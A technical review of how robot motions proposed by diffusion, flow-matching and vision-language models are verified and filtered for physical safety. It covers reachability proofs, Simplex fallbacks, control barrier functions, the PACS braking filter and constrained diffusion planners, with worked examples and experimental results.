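Verifying a ten-second run of a simulated wheeled robot took 101 seconds. Verifying a five-second flight by a quadcopter confined to a vertical plane took 123 seconds on average, and verifying a flight of the same length in three dimensions took 36 minutes. These times are acceptable for building a library in advance, but far too long to check a proposal that a robot is about to carry out.

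When the planar quadcopter tracked plans without verification, at most 94.4% of a planner's plans were safe. Nath and colleagues found diffusion and flow-matching plans that they could certify as safe for every start in the same set, raising the figure to 100%. They also certified 100% in the scene where only 16% of the vision-language model's plans had been safe. These gains come from selection, since the lower figures include all sampled plans and the 100% applies only to those that passed verification.

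In another test, Nath and colleagues ran a million simulations of a planar quadcopter flying past an obstacle and recorded seven collisions. At that rate, a thousand simulations would find no collision 99.3% of the time. The reachability computation produced boxes that overlapped the obstacle straight away. Nath and colleagues treat this overlap as certifying that a collision is possible. The seven simulated collisions do establish that, but the overlap only means that the proof of safety has failed, because the boxes over-approximate where the quadcopter can go.

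Nath and colleagues also compared SaGe-MP with a neural control barrier function, a learned function that should stay non-negative as long as the system is safe. The software overrode the controller whenever this function indicated danger, yet only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. The researchers report that training enforced the required conditions only at sampled states. The result therefore counts only against unverified barrier functions.

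Enlarging the tracking controller reduced its errors and shrank the true reachable set, but the boxes computed to bound that set grew. An engineer who wants a proof may therefore have to accept a controller that performs slightly worse.

In the two hardware demonstrations, a wheeled robot followed plans from the vision-language model, one of which took it over the food item. The robot stayed inside the computed boxes both times, although its controller had been trained only on plans from a different kind of planner. These results are consistent with the assumed dynamics and disturbances, but two runs would probably miss a fault that occurs once in a hundred.

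The starting sets were also narrow. The quadcopters' starting positions could vary by 10 or 15 centimetres in the tests with known equations of motion, but their starting angles and speeds had to match the specified values exactly. The proof therefore does not cover a drone that is already drifting when it begins the plan. A further test replaced the planar quadcopter's equations with a neural network trained on simulated flights. This test succeeded under much easier conditions, with a permitted starting range a third as wide and a disturbance bound of 0.01 instead of 0.25.

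### Faster proofs

The computed boxes depend on the plan and the robot but not on the obstacles. If an obstacle moves, the software can compare the stored boxes with the new map, which took Nath and colleagues about 0.12 seconds for a grid of starting positions. A library of plans can therefore remain useful when obstacles move, as long as at least one stored plan still avoids them.

Shen and Chou speed up the reachability computation. Their tool, DiffReach, processes the run one step at a time, using fixed-size arrays that suit a graphics processor. It was about 100 times faster than a CROWN-based computation over the whole horizon, but its bounds were slightly looser. On a real robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block, it computed reachable sets for candidate action sequences and chose a new plan about ten times a second. That is fast enough to check the current proposal instead of replacing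 it with a stored one. PACS, the safety filter for the sorting arm, also uses reachable sets during motion.

The planner that Shen and Chou built around DiffReach penalises action sequences with unsafe reachable sets but does not reject them, so it can still choose one if every candidate has an unsafe reachable set. They describe the hardware test as qualitative and name two unsolved problems: long horizons and motions with a lot of contact, which include most of what robot arms do.

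### Searching a generative model for safe outputs

Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) verify the generative model itself in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*. Their method relies on a given input noise vector z always producing the same path G(z), which holds if the model adds no further noise during generation. They search the space of noise vectors, called the latent space, for boxes in which every z produces a path that meets a specification.

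The specification uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "stay on the road throughout, and eventually turn left". Each path gets a score for how far it is from violating the specification. The search starts at a random z and follows the gradient of this score uphill. The software then draws a small box around the result, extending 0.01 in each direction, and uses auto_LiRPA to try to prove that every path generated from the box complies. After each success, the software expands the box by 0.005 and tries again, until the proof fails or the box meets another. The modified model draws its noise only from the certified boxes and keeps the original relative probabilities within them.

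One task was to cross a field of obstacles and reach a goal. Every training path succeeded, but only 9% of the diffusion model's paths did. The rate was 11% for a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of model that turns noise into an output in a single pass. Ordinary guidance, which follows the gradient without proving anything, raised the rate to 56% for the diffusion model and 96% for the GAN. Certified guidance raised it to 100% for both, as the proof requires.

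One verification took about two minutes for a GAN and about two hours for a diffusion model. Growing a single box from 0.01 to 0.05 takes nine verifications, or 18 hours for a diffusion model. After that preparation, drawing 200 compliant diffusion paths took two seconds, compared with about an hour for ordinary guidance.

Giacomarra and colleagues had to simplify the diffusion model to make it verifiable. They used only six denoising passes, fewer than the sorting arm's policy uses, removed the noise that the passes normally add, and shortened the paths to between 15 and 17 points. A three-dimensional drone task was still too large for the diffusion model, though not for the GAN.

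The certified boxes also cover very little of the latent space. A diffusion model's noise vector has as many numbers as its output, so a path of 17 points in a plane needs a vector of 34 numbers. Under the usual normal distribution, even a box extending 0.5 in each direction around the centre would hold less than one part in 100 trillion of the probability. Different noise vectors can produce similar paths, so the loss of variety may be much smaller than this figure suggests. Still, the boxes probably exclude most of the safe paths the original model could propose.

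Each certified guidance proof applies to one fixed condition, such as a particular starting position, and a new starting position requires a new search. The proof covers only the generated path and doesn't model the vehicle's dynamics or disturbances, so a path that bends more sharply than the vehicle can turn would pass. SaGe-MP proves how the robot moves, but only for one plan, while certified guidance covers where the plan goes for every noise vector in a box.

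The tracking example suggests a way to combine them. If every certified path stays at least 0.15 metres from the obstacles and the controller keeps its error below 0.15 metres on all such paths, the executed motion is safe. SaGe-MP's bounds hold for one plan at a time, so this would require a controller with an error bound that does not depend on the plan.

### Bounding a policy that uses a camera

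Certified guidance does not use camera images, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include them in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*. They examine how much a robot's actions change if its camera has shifted slightly. Bounds passed through a large image network would become useless, so they leave that network out of the calculation. They measure how far camera shifts move the network's compressed output, then pass a box of that size through a small flow-matching policy.

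Each flow step adds a fraction of the velocity v(x) to x, so x appears twice in the formula. As with e and u in the tracking example, treating the two appearances as independent would inflate the result. Huang and colleagues keep them linked and prove that the computed set encloses every action the box can produce. They also train the policy to keep this set small, which reduced the effect of camera shifts without harming performance on simulated manipulation tasks.

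This enclosure is a hard bound for the box, but the box comes from measurements and covers 95% of the shifts in a held-out sample of 180 states. The final guarantee is therefore probabilistic and applies to camera positions drawn from a specified distribution. The guarantee limits only how far the actions can change, so someone still has to show that the original actions were safe and that the permitted change cannot cause a collision.

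### Which changes the proof covers

Nath and colleagues describe their guarantees as hard and robust to distribution shift, in contrast to conformal prediction, a statistical method whose error rate depends on new cases being exchangeable with the calibration cases. The claim is correct for the planner's inputs. An unfamiliar photograph or a strange instruction may lead to a terrible plan, but the software checks the plan itself, and the proof does not depend on the planner's training data. If the plan is unlike any the tracking controller has followed before, the controller may track it badly, in which case the boxes grow and the plan fails the check.

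The proof depends on the dynamics model f. The simulated planar quadcopter has a mass of 0.5 kilograms. If it carried an extra 0.25 kilograms, the thrust calculated for hovering would let it accelerate downwards at 3.3 metres per second squared. The controller might recover, but the proof would not cover this case because the boxes were computed for the lighter aircraft. If f is itself a learned network, the proof applies to that network, and the real machine may behave differently. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees hold with respect to the learned dynamics, and suggest adding a measured bound on the model's error. A bound obtained with conformal prediction would reintroduce the statistical assumptions that a hard guarantee was meant to avoid.

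The same limitation applies to the map and the disturbance bound. An obstacle missing from the map does not restrict S, so a plan that runs through it can pass the check. Nath and colleagues assume that the disturbance bound is known in advance, and note that engineers can also estimate it from data. If those data came from a dry floor, the estimate might be 0.02 metres, as in the tracking example, even though the robot will face 0.08 metres on a wet floor. Distribution shift can therefore still invalidate the proof by making the measurements behind its assumptions unrepresentative.

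SaGe-MP's boxes also apply only to separate moments, 0.05 or 0.1 seconds apart. A quadcopter flying at two metres per second travels 10 centimetres in 0.05 seconds, which is enough to clip the corner of an obstacle between checks. An engineer can enlarge the obstacles to allow for this, or use a method that bounds the motion between steps, as DiffReach does for continuous-time models.

Finally, the verification software can be wrong. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which builds on auto_LiRPA, solved 3,164 problems and had one such failure. The fourth-place tool had 94. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on a processor that rounds every number. Ladner and colleagues changed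 the competition's rules to handle borderline cases consistently, but say that this doesn't remove the underlying problem. In the longer term, they want to require each tool to produce a proof whenever it declares a property true, so that engineers can check the result without trusting the tool.

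## Checking and overriding actions during execution

Nobody can prove in advance that a plan will avoid a person's hand, because the hand may move after the robot has started. The software therefore also has to check the robot's actions while the robot is moving. A safety filter between the model and the motors does this, and it can pass on, change or replace each proposed action.

### An untrusted controller with a trusted fallback

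Many of these filters follow Simplex, a design that was already about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it. Simplex pairs an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified with a baseline controller that is simple enough to verify. A decision module monitors the state and hands control to the baseline controller when the advanced one is about to cause a violation.

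*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies this design to large pretrained models and notes that the two controllers need not be equally capable. For the sorting arm, the baseline controller only has to brake. In Auto GCAS, an aviation example from Hobbs and colleagues, the fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft from crashing into the ground. NVIDIA's arbitration between two driving stacks follows a similar pattern. ASTM has a standard for this kind of run-time assurance.

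The car two feet from the wall shows why the decision module can't only check whether the next state is safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the machine safe from there indefinitely. A common rule is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the greatest distance the state can move in one time step, and switch to the baseline controller as soon as the machine leaves this smaller set.

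Finding a nonlinear machine's recoverable states in advance is difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with a design that checks one plan at a time and doesn't require either controller to be verified beforehand. The advanced controller proposes a command, and the baseline controller adds commands that should bring the machine to a state where it can safely remain, such as a standstill. The decision module then checks the whole sequence against the dynamics model, using a simulation if there are no disturbances and reachable sets if there are. The module replaces the stored sequence with the new one if it passes, and keeps the old one if the new one fails or the check takes too long. The machine then carries out the next command in the stored sequence.

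The proof of safety is by induction. Suppose the stored command sequence would keep the machine safe indefinitely from its present state. The module replaces it only with another sequence that would do the same. After the machine carries out the first command, the remaining commands still keep it safe, so the assumption also holds at the next step. A robot that starts at rest has such a sequence from the beginning, because it can stay where it is. The proof requires an accurate dynamics model and a correct check, but it places no conditions on what the generative model proposes.

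A decision module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem, but the robot would never move. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a way to recover, the baseline controller always finds one, and the module accepts every safe sequence.

Black-Box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. Without it, the baseline controller, a set of neural networks intended for encounters between two aircraft, let two of three aircraft come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex was set to require 1,500 feet of separation and kept the three at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet. That six-inch margin is meaningful only in simulation, because the check assumed that nothing would disturb the aircraft.

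### A stopping check worked by hand

A ground robot's fallback is usually to stop. Suppose a robot moves towards a person at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Its sensors and software take 0.1 seconds to react. The person approaches at up to 1.6 metres per second. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) gives this limit as an example for any part of the body.

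During the delay, the robot travels 0.10 metres. Braking takes another 0.5 seconds and covers 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres. The person can keep moving for the whole 0.6 seconds and cover 0.96 metres. The separation needed is therefore

0.10 + 0.25 + 0.96 = 1.31 metres

By the induction argument, the robot may take its next step only if this much separation will remain afterwards. The gap can close at 2.6 metres per second, so a robot that checks every millisecond needs an extra 2.6 millimetres of separation. The extra distance grows to 52 centimetres if the robot checks only when a new action chunk arrives, which for the sorting arm is every fifth of a second.

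The person's movement accounts for most of the 1.31 metres. If the robot moves at half the speed, it needs only 0.67 metres, because the person has less time to approach before it stops. Stronger brakes also reduce the distance, but even a robot that could stop instantly would need 0.26 metres because of the delay. If the person runs at 3 metres per second, the required separation is 2.15 metres. A check that assumes 1.6 metres per second would still pass at 1.31 metres, and the robot could still be moving when they collide. Once the robot has stopped, it counts as safe under the rule even if the person walks into it.

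### Control barrier functions

The stopping check only accepts or rejects an action. A control barrier function allows the filter to adjust the action instead. It is a function h(x) that is non-negative in a set of states C, which lies inside the safe set S. The filter permits only inputs u that satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside C but not at all at the boundary. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) shows that a machine that starts in C and always satisfies such a condition stays in C, a property known as forward invariance. For example, suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall in metres and α(h) = 2h. The robot may approach the wall at up to 0.8 metres per second when it is 0.4 metres away, but at no more than 0.2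 metres per second when it is 0.1 metres away.

If the model's proposed action a breaks the condition, the filter looks for the closest action that satisfies it:

minimise ‖u − a‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

When the input enters the equations of motion linearly, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve within a millisecond. Suppose the robot is 0.25 metres from the wall, and the model proposes moving at 1 metre per second towards it and 0.5 along it. The filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 0.5 and leaves the speed along it unchanged. This keeps the robot safe but takes it off the path the model proposed.

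The guarantee depends on a suitable choice of h. Using distance alone works only if the robot can change its speed instantly. If it brakes from speed v at 2 metres per second squared, h must be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, v²/4. The motors' limits can also conflict with the safety condition, leaving no input that satisfies both. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) works out where an input satisfying both is certain to exist for linear systems. Elsewhere, the engineer still needs a fallback for when there is no such input. Black-Box Simplex always has a fallback because it keeps its last verified plan.

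A filtered robot can also get stuck. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses unwanted equilibria, where the robot comes to rest away from its goal, and limit cycles, where it repeats the same motion forever. If the goal lies directly behind a post, for instance, the filter removes the robot's forward motion, and the robot has no sideways motion to get around the post. Other researchers apply barrier conditions earlier, while the model is still generating the proposal.

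### Braking along the policy's own path

PACS, the path-consistent safety filter on the sorting arm, slows the arm down but never diverts it from its path. Römer and colleagues (November 2025, revised 2026) designed it around the fact that the policy receives camera images and joint angles but no velocities. At any given position, the policy therefore receives the same joint angles whether the arm has slowed down or is moving at full speed, so braking doesn't in itself create an unfamiliar input.

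For each new chunk, PACS adds up the proposed joint movements to get a series of waypoints. It then computes the fastest trajectory through them that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. This takes about 5 milliseconds. PACS then runs a safety check a thousand times a second. Each check combines one short step along the trajectory with a complete braking manoeuvre along the same path, then computes all the space the arm could occupy until it stops and the space the person could occupy in that time. If the two don't overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. One check takes 0.20 milliseconds on average.

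This is the same induction argument, with standing still as the permanently safe state. PACS takes the argument and its reachable sets from SARA shield, the framework of Thumm and colleagues. SARA shield can also permit contact if the arm's kinetic energy stays below the level that would cause pain or injury. The limit depends on the body part and on whether the arm could trap it. Römer and colleagues used 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move away, 0.014 joules for a trapped hand and 0.001 joules for an eye. If the moving part of the arm behaves like a mass of 2 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of about 51, 12 and 3 centimetres per second.

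In simulation, they tested three standard tasks with 100 runs of each, while a ball moved over the table in fixed patterns. In Lift, the arm picks up a cube. Can and Square are harder. The share of runs in which the arm completed the task was as follows:

| Controller | Lift | Can | Square | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual controller, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS trajectories, filter off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
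| Barrier-function filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| PACS, no contact permitted | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, low-energy contact permitted | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Römer and colleagues conclude that PACS preserves the policy's success rate, which is true when PACS is compared with their own system with the filter switched off. That system follows the same trajectories without braking and has a mean success rate of 0.70, whereas the policy's usual controller has a mean of 0.91. The difference of 21 percentage points is therefore present even without braking. The usual controller moves the gripper directly towards the proposed positions, while PACS and the unfiltered system first convert those positions into joint angles. Römer and colleagues think that small errors in this conversion caused most of the loss, which was greatest in the Square task. Braking does not seem to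 reduce the success rate, but an engineer who replaced the usual controller with PACS in these tasks would lose about a fifth of the successful runs.

The barrier-function filter used the same conversion, so its baseline is also 0.70, but with the filter the result fell to nearly zero. This was only one implementation, and a different barrier function might do better.

A version of PACS that treated each action separately, instead of fitting one trajectory to the whole chunk, averaged only 0.41 without contact and 0.44 with it. A filter that accepts one goal at a time makes the arm stop at every waypoint or skip some.

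On the real arm, the policies proposed joint movements directly, so this conversion was unnecessary. There were three tasks with people, and each combination of task, policy and filter setting had 30 runs. The filter changed the number of successes by at most one run in 30. Success went from 77% to 80% in sorting and stayed at 63% in feeding, where the arm put a fork into a mouth and withdrew it. In the handover task, where the arm took a block from a moving hand, success went from 100% to 97% with one policy and from 77% to 80% with SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. Every unfiltered run in all three tasks broke its safety rule, and in unfiltered feeding the arm was in violation 85% of the time. With PACS there were no violations. The counted feeding runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

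These results support the claim of preserved success better than the simulations do. The safety guarantee assumes a known limit on measurement error, as well as limits on how far the arm strays from its trajectory, how late the measurements arrive, and how fast people move and accelerate. In their experiments, Thumm and colleagues met the measurement assumptions with a motion-tracking system, which a kitchen or care home is unlikely to have.

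### Safe detours into unfamiliar states

Römer and colleagues also ran the sorting task with a barrier-function filter, and success fell to 43%, compared with 80% for PACS. A plot of the gripper's path suggests that this happened because the barrier function pushed the arm away when the person came near, often out of the region that the demonstrations covered. The policy had no examples of how to continue from there and often failed to recover. A safety filter can therefore cause a distribution shift in which the arm avoids hitting anyone but the policy no longer produces useful proposals.

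Braking along the path avoids this problem when the hazard is a hand that will soon move away. But if a box blocks the path, the arm will stop in front of it and wait. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with a real arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always in the direct path. The study used two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, and ran each setting 20 times.

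Without a filter, both models hit the obstacle in every run. A barrier-function filter prevented every collision, but it reduced π0.5's completion rate from 30% in one task and 45% in the other to 5% in both. With the filter, GR00T completed 40% of runs in each task, down from 70% in the drawer task but no worse than before in the sponge task.

Huang and colleagues kept the filter the same and changed the demonstrations. For each task, they added 150 demonstrations to 50 ordinary ones. When the added demonstrations were also ordinary, the filtered models performed as just described. When the added demonstrations took curved or sideways routes to the goal, with no obstacle present, success with the filter was between 65% and 75%. When they showed the arm passing above, to the left or to the right of an obstacle, success was between 75% and 90%. The total number of demonstrations was the same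 in each case, so the gain came from their variety.

The robot still needed the filter after training on the new demonstrations. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of sponge runs after training on varied routes and in 65% after training on avoidance. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding demonstrations brings the training data closer to the states a filtered robot visits, but only if the new demonstrations are closer to those states than the old ones. Nobody knows these states when collecting the data, so engineers can't use the theorem to choose which demonstrations to record.

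Filters don't always reduce success. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a barrier-function filter called AEGIS to π0.5 in simulated scenes with stationary obstacles, and success rose by nearly 10%. A collision can ruin a task, for instance by catching the arm on an obstacle, so preventing it may help more than the detour hurts. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports that a filter that looks ahead with an exact simulator had little effect on success. The filter raised safety by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. The largest change in success was a fall from 88% to 83%, and the others were no more than three points. Even with an exact simulator, the filter made a few episodes unsafe that had been safe without it.

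AEGIS has no such model, so it must find the obstacle in camera images. A vision-language model names the one object most likely to be in the way, a detector locates it, and depth cameras measure its surface as a cloud of points. The software encloses the points in an ellipsoid, and h is the gap between this ellipsoid and another around the gripper. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system identifies it correctly and both ellipsoids fully enclose their objects. The theorem doesn't cover the rest of the arm or a second obstacle. The software discards the 20% of points furthest from the centre as measurement errors. If some of those points belong to the obstacle, for example to the handle of a jug, the ellipsoid may not enclose the whole obstacle.

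These assumptions evidently fail quite often. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports that the share of AEGIS runs without a collision ranged from 32% to 100% across eight scenarios where the robot handles objects. In the worst scenario, π0.5 completed the task in 92% of runs with the filter and 6% without it, but two thirds of the filtered runs involved a collision. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that a filter is working as the theorem describes.

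### Learning the safe set from images

Some hazards are hard to express as an equation. For example, whether sweets will spill from an open bag depends on how the bag bends and where the sweets lie inside it. Latent safety filters learn the boundary between safe and unsafe states from images. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) start with a world model, a network that compresses each camera observation into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change z. People label recorded images as failures or not. From these labels, another network learns a margin ℓ(z), which is positive for safe states and negative for failures.

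The margin describes only the present moment, and the filter also has to determine whether a spill is still avoidable. It uses a value V, defined by

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

where z′ is the latent state that follows action a. V is the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it always takes the safest action from now on. If the margin is 3 now but will fall to −1 whatever the robot does, V is −1, so the state is already unsafe although nothing has spilled. The states with non-negative V play the same role as the recoverable states in Simplex. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, supplies an approximation of V and a fallback policy that tries to keep it high.

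Earlier latent filters switched to the fallback policy whenever V became too low. Nakamura and colleagues instead choose the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies a barrier condition, under which V may shrink by at most a fixed fraction in each step, such as 15%. This required two changes to the training. The margin learned from yes-or-no labels jumped abruptly at the boundary, so V changed little as the system approached it, and they added a penalty to make the margin change more gradually. The training data for V also came from the cautious fallback policy, which rarely did anything like the task, so they mixed in trajectories from a policy that attempted it.

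Nakamura and colleagues tested the result on a real arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets, with 60 attempts for each method. The diffusion policy alone succeeded in 38% of attempts and spilled the sweets in the other 62%. The switching filter prevented every spill, but the arm failed to lift the bag in 62% of attempts. With the new filter, the arm again spilled nothing and succeeded in 80% of attempts, though it still failed to lift the bag in 60% of attempts from one of the three starting arrangements. They attribute some of the failures to the filter pushing the policy outside its training data, as in the sorting task.

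They state that their method provides no formal guarantee, because the latent states, the predictions and V are all learned approximations. The filter also protects only against failures that people labelled and that are visible in the images. With PACS, an engineer can measure the arm's tracking error and compare it with the assumed limit, but V can't be checked this way because nobody knows its true value for a bag of sweets.

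Filters of this kind have done less well on broader tasks. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters that take their safety rule from a written instruction. Filters given the simulation's exact state were more reliable than those given images, which still had high collision rates in a grasping task and a wiping task.

In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained shared filters for several two-armed robots in simulation. A conventional planner that ignored an added obstacle collided with it in 64.1% of episodes. The filter reduced this to 39.8% on the robots used in training and 49.8% on robots left out of it. On one of the left-out robots, however, the collision rate rose from 51.6% to 56.0%. Task completion also fell on the robots used in training, from 32.2% to 23.7%. Each filter decision took 73 milliseconds, but the controller issued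 a new action every 40 milliseconds. The simulation could wait for the filter, whereas a moving robot would have carried out the next action before the decision was ready.

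## Putting safety constraints inside the generation process

A filter applied to finished proposals can push a robot into states from which the model has no useful continuation, as happened when a barrier function pushed the sorting arm aside. A diffusion model builds its plan over many passes, so an engineer can instead apply the constraint between passes and let the later ones adjust the rest of the plan to fit the correction. This works without retraining, even for constraints that didn't exist during training, such as a new obstacle.

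### Guidance and projection

The weakest method, guidance, nudges the plan with a cost gradient. In each pass, the network predicts a mean μ for the slightly cleaner path, and the computer draws the path from a normal distribution around μ with variance Σ. Guidance moves the mean to

μ + sΣv

where v is the gradient of a score that rises as the path improves, and s sets the strength of the nudge. Römer, Brunke and colleagues, in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Trajectory-Level Diffusion Models*, steer plans towards a goal this way but reject the method for safety. A learned safety score can't account for obstacles that appear only after training, and someone would have to choose how to trade safety against the task. In a maze test by Xiao and colleagues, guided plans still crossed the obstacles, and the task score fell from 1.60 to 0.38.

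Projection is a stricter method that replaces the path z produced by a pass with the nearest path x that satisfies the constraints, found by minimising ‖x − z‖². Römer, Brunke and colleagues do this one waypoint at a time, moving any waypoint inside an unsafe region to just outside it. Their guarantee requires that the regions don't overlap, because moving a waypoint out of one could otherwise put it in another. They also point out that correcting the output of a model that generates in a single step can easily make the path impossible to follow, because no later pass smooths it.

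Projection moves a waypoint only as far as the boundary. Suppose a path runs straight through the centre of a round post with a radius of 0.5 metres, and its waypoints are 0.2 metres apart. The waypoints 0.1 metres before and after the centre move to opposite sides of the post, one metre apart. Both satisfy the constraint, but a robot going directly from one to the other would hit the post. Later passes may repair this, unless it happens in the final projection.

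### SafeDiffuser's invariance condition

SafeDiffuser, the method of Xiao and colleagues, applies a barrier condition to the denoising passes. Let b(p) be a function that is non-negative when waypoint p is safe, and let ν be the velocity at which denoising moves p from one pass to the next. Every waypoint must satisfy, in every pass,

∇b(p) · ν + r₁ + α(b(p) − r₂) ≥ 0

where r₁ and r₂ are terms that relax or tighten the condition. A quadratic program finds the ν closest to the one the model proposed, much as a safety filter does with actions.

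In the basic version, r₁ is zero, r₂ is a small margin γ, and α multiplies its input by a constant ε. If a waypoint starts inside an obstacle, its shortfall γ − b(p) shrinks at least exponentially, and after N passes at most a fraction e^(−εN) of it remains. Xiao and colleagues choose γ to be at least as large as this remainder, so b(p) can't be negative at the end.

Xiao and colleagues prove that if the condition holds for every waypoint in every pass, every waypoint of the finished plan satisfies b(p) ≥ 0, even though the plan began as noise. The theorem does not cover the robot's motion. The velocity ν describes how a point shifts during a computation, so the proof does not use the dynamics model f. They leave the motion between waypoints to a separate low-level controller. The function b must also be known and differentiable.

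When Xiao and colleagues applied the correction only in the last pass, some plans still violated the constraints. They found that it needed at least three passes, and used ten to leave a margin. Solving the full quadratic program raised the time per pass from 0.006 to 0.106 seconds, but a formula that handles only the two most pressing constraints reduced it to 0.007 seconds.

### Waypoints stuck at the boundary

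Xiao and colleagues say a waypoint is in a local trap when it sits exactly on the boundary and more than a set distance from the previous waypoint, as in the example of the post. This happens because a waypoint that becomes safe early on can't cross the obstacle again, even if the model would later place it on the other side. In the maze test, every plan from the basic version had at least two trapped waypoints.

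Xiao and colleagues propose two remedies for local traps. The relaxed version lets waypoints break the condition, with a penalty, during the early passes and enforces it strictly only in the last ten. The time-varying version starts with a tiny obstacle and grows it to full size as the noise disappears. The researchers list both versions as free of local traps, but in their results between 36% and 48% of these plans still had at least one. They also suggest running all three versions and choosing a plan without trapped waypoints.

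The task score hardly reflects this problem. It was 1.60 without constraints and between 1.52 and 1.59 for the safe versions, including the basic one, which had traps in every plan. An engineer would have to check directly for large gaps between waypoints.

### Constraints that hold on average

In *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Oxford pose the problem differently. Let g(x) measure how far a path x violates a constraint, with negative values for paths that satisfy it. They look for a distribution q that stays as close as possible to the model's own distribution, subject to

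E[g(x)] ≤ 0, for x drawn from q

This constraint only requires the average of g over samples to be at most zero, so individual paths can still collide. Suppose half the sampled paths clear an obstacle by 0.3 metres (g = −0.3) and the other half cut 0.1 metres into it (g = 0.1). The average is −0.1, which satisfies the constraint even though half the paths collide. If paths can clear the obstacle by up to 2 metres and each colliding path cuts in by 0.1 metres, the constraint allows up to 2/(2 + 0.1), or about 95%, of the paths to collide.

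Zhang and colleagues give a version for individual samples, which replaces g with max(g, 0). Because max(g, 0) is never negative, safe paths can't offset unsafe ones, and an average of zero means the probability of a violation is zero. For cases that need a differentiable constraint, they suggest the smooth approximation g/(1 + e^(−g)). This function is negative for safe paths, which lets safe paths offset unsafe ones again. In the example above, it gives −0.128 for the safe paths and 0.052 for the colliding ones, so the average is still below zero and the distribution satisfies the constraint.

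The primal-dual method of Zhang and colleagues weights violations by a multiplier λ, which rises while the average violation is positive and falls, though never below zero, while it is negative. Each pass moves the path along the gradient of the model's log-probability minus λ∇g, which amounts to guidance with an automatically adjusted strength. A second method, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty on the squared violation. They prove that the primal-dual method converges to a local optimum as the number of passes goes to infinity, but a real planner stops after a fixed number.

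In the larger of two mazes, the total violation per plan fell from 12.4 to 0.07 with the primal-dual method and to 0.03 with the augmented Lagrangian, with about 30% more computing time per pass. Projection and SafeDiffuser both reduced it to zero, but projection took roughly 4 times as long as the unconstrained model and SafeDiffuser took roughly 100 times as long.

### Safe plans, unsafe runs

Plans that satisfied the constraints exactly did not always produce the safest motion. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit on one joint. Projected plans never broke the limit, yet the total violation during execution was 0.61, compared with 1.12 for the unconstrained model. Augmented Lagrangian plans broke the limit slightly, by 0.08, but the violation during execution rounded to zero.

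The planner in this test outputs only states, and a separate inverse dynamics network works out the action that leads from one state to the next. Zhang and colleagues think the augmented Lagrangian plans stayed closer to the expert data, where this network is more reliable. They also assume that the inputs have no limits, although all real motors do.

Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) argue in *DiRecT* that earlier methods go wrong by constraining the noisy intermediate paths. Only the finished path has to avoid the obstacles, and forcing partly denoised paths to avoid them too can push those paths away from what the model learned. DiRecT therefore lets each denoising pass run normally, then predicts the clean path that will result. A solver finds the closest path to this prediction that satisfies the constraints, and DiRecT shifts the noisy path by the difference between the two, scaled to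 the current noise level. The last pass returns the solver's path directly.

The accompanying proof shows that the plan satisfies the constraints if the solver succeeds in the last pass. That would be true of any method that ends with a successful projection, so the case for DiRecT rests on the experiments. In one, a ball had to cross a simulated maze with two added obstacles. Each method generated a single plan, and a simple feedback controller followed it. The results for the broad version of the maze, with 100 trials per method, were as follows:

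| Method | Safe plans | Safe runs | Task score | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 1.60 | 0.3 |
| Projection | 100% | 22% | 1.12 | 46 |
| Primal-dual | 100% | 17% | 0.27 | 6 |
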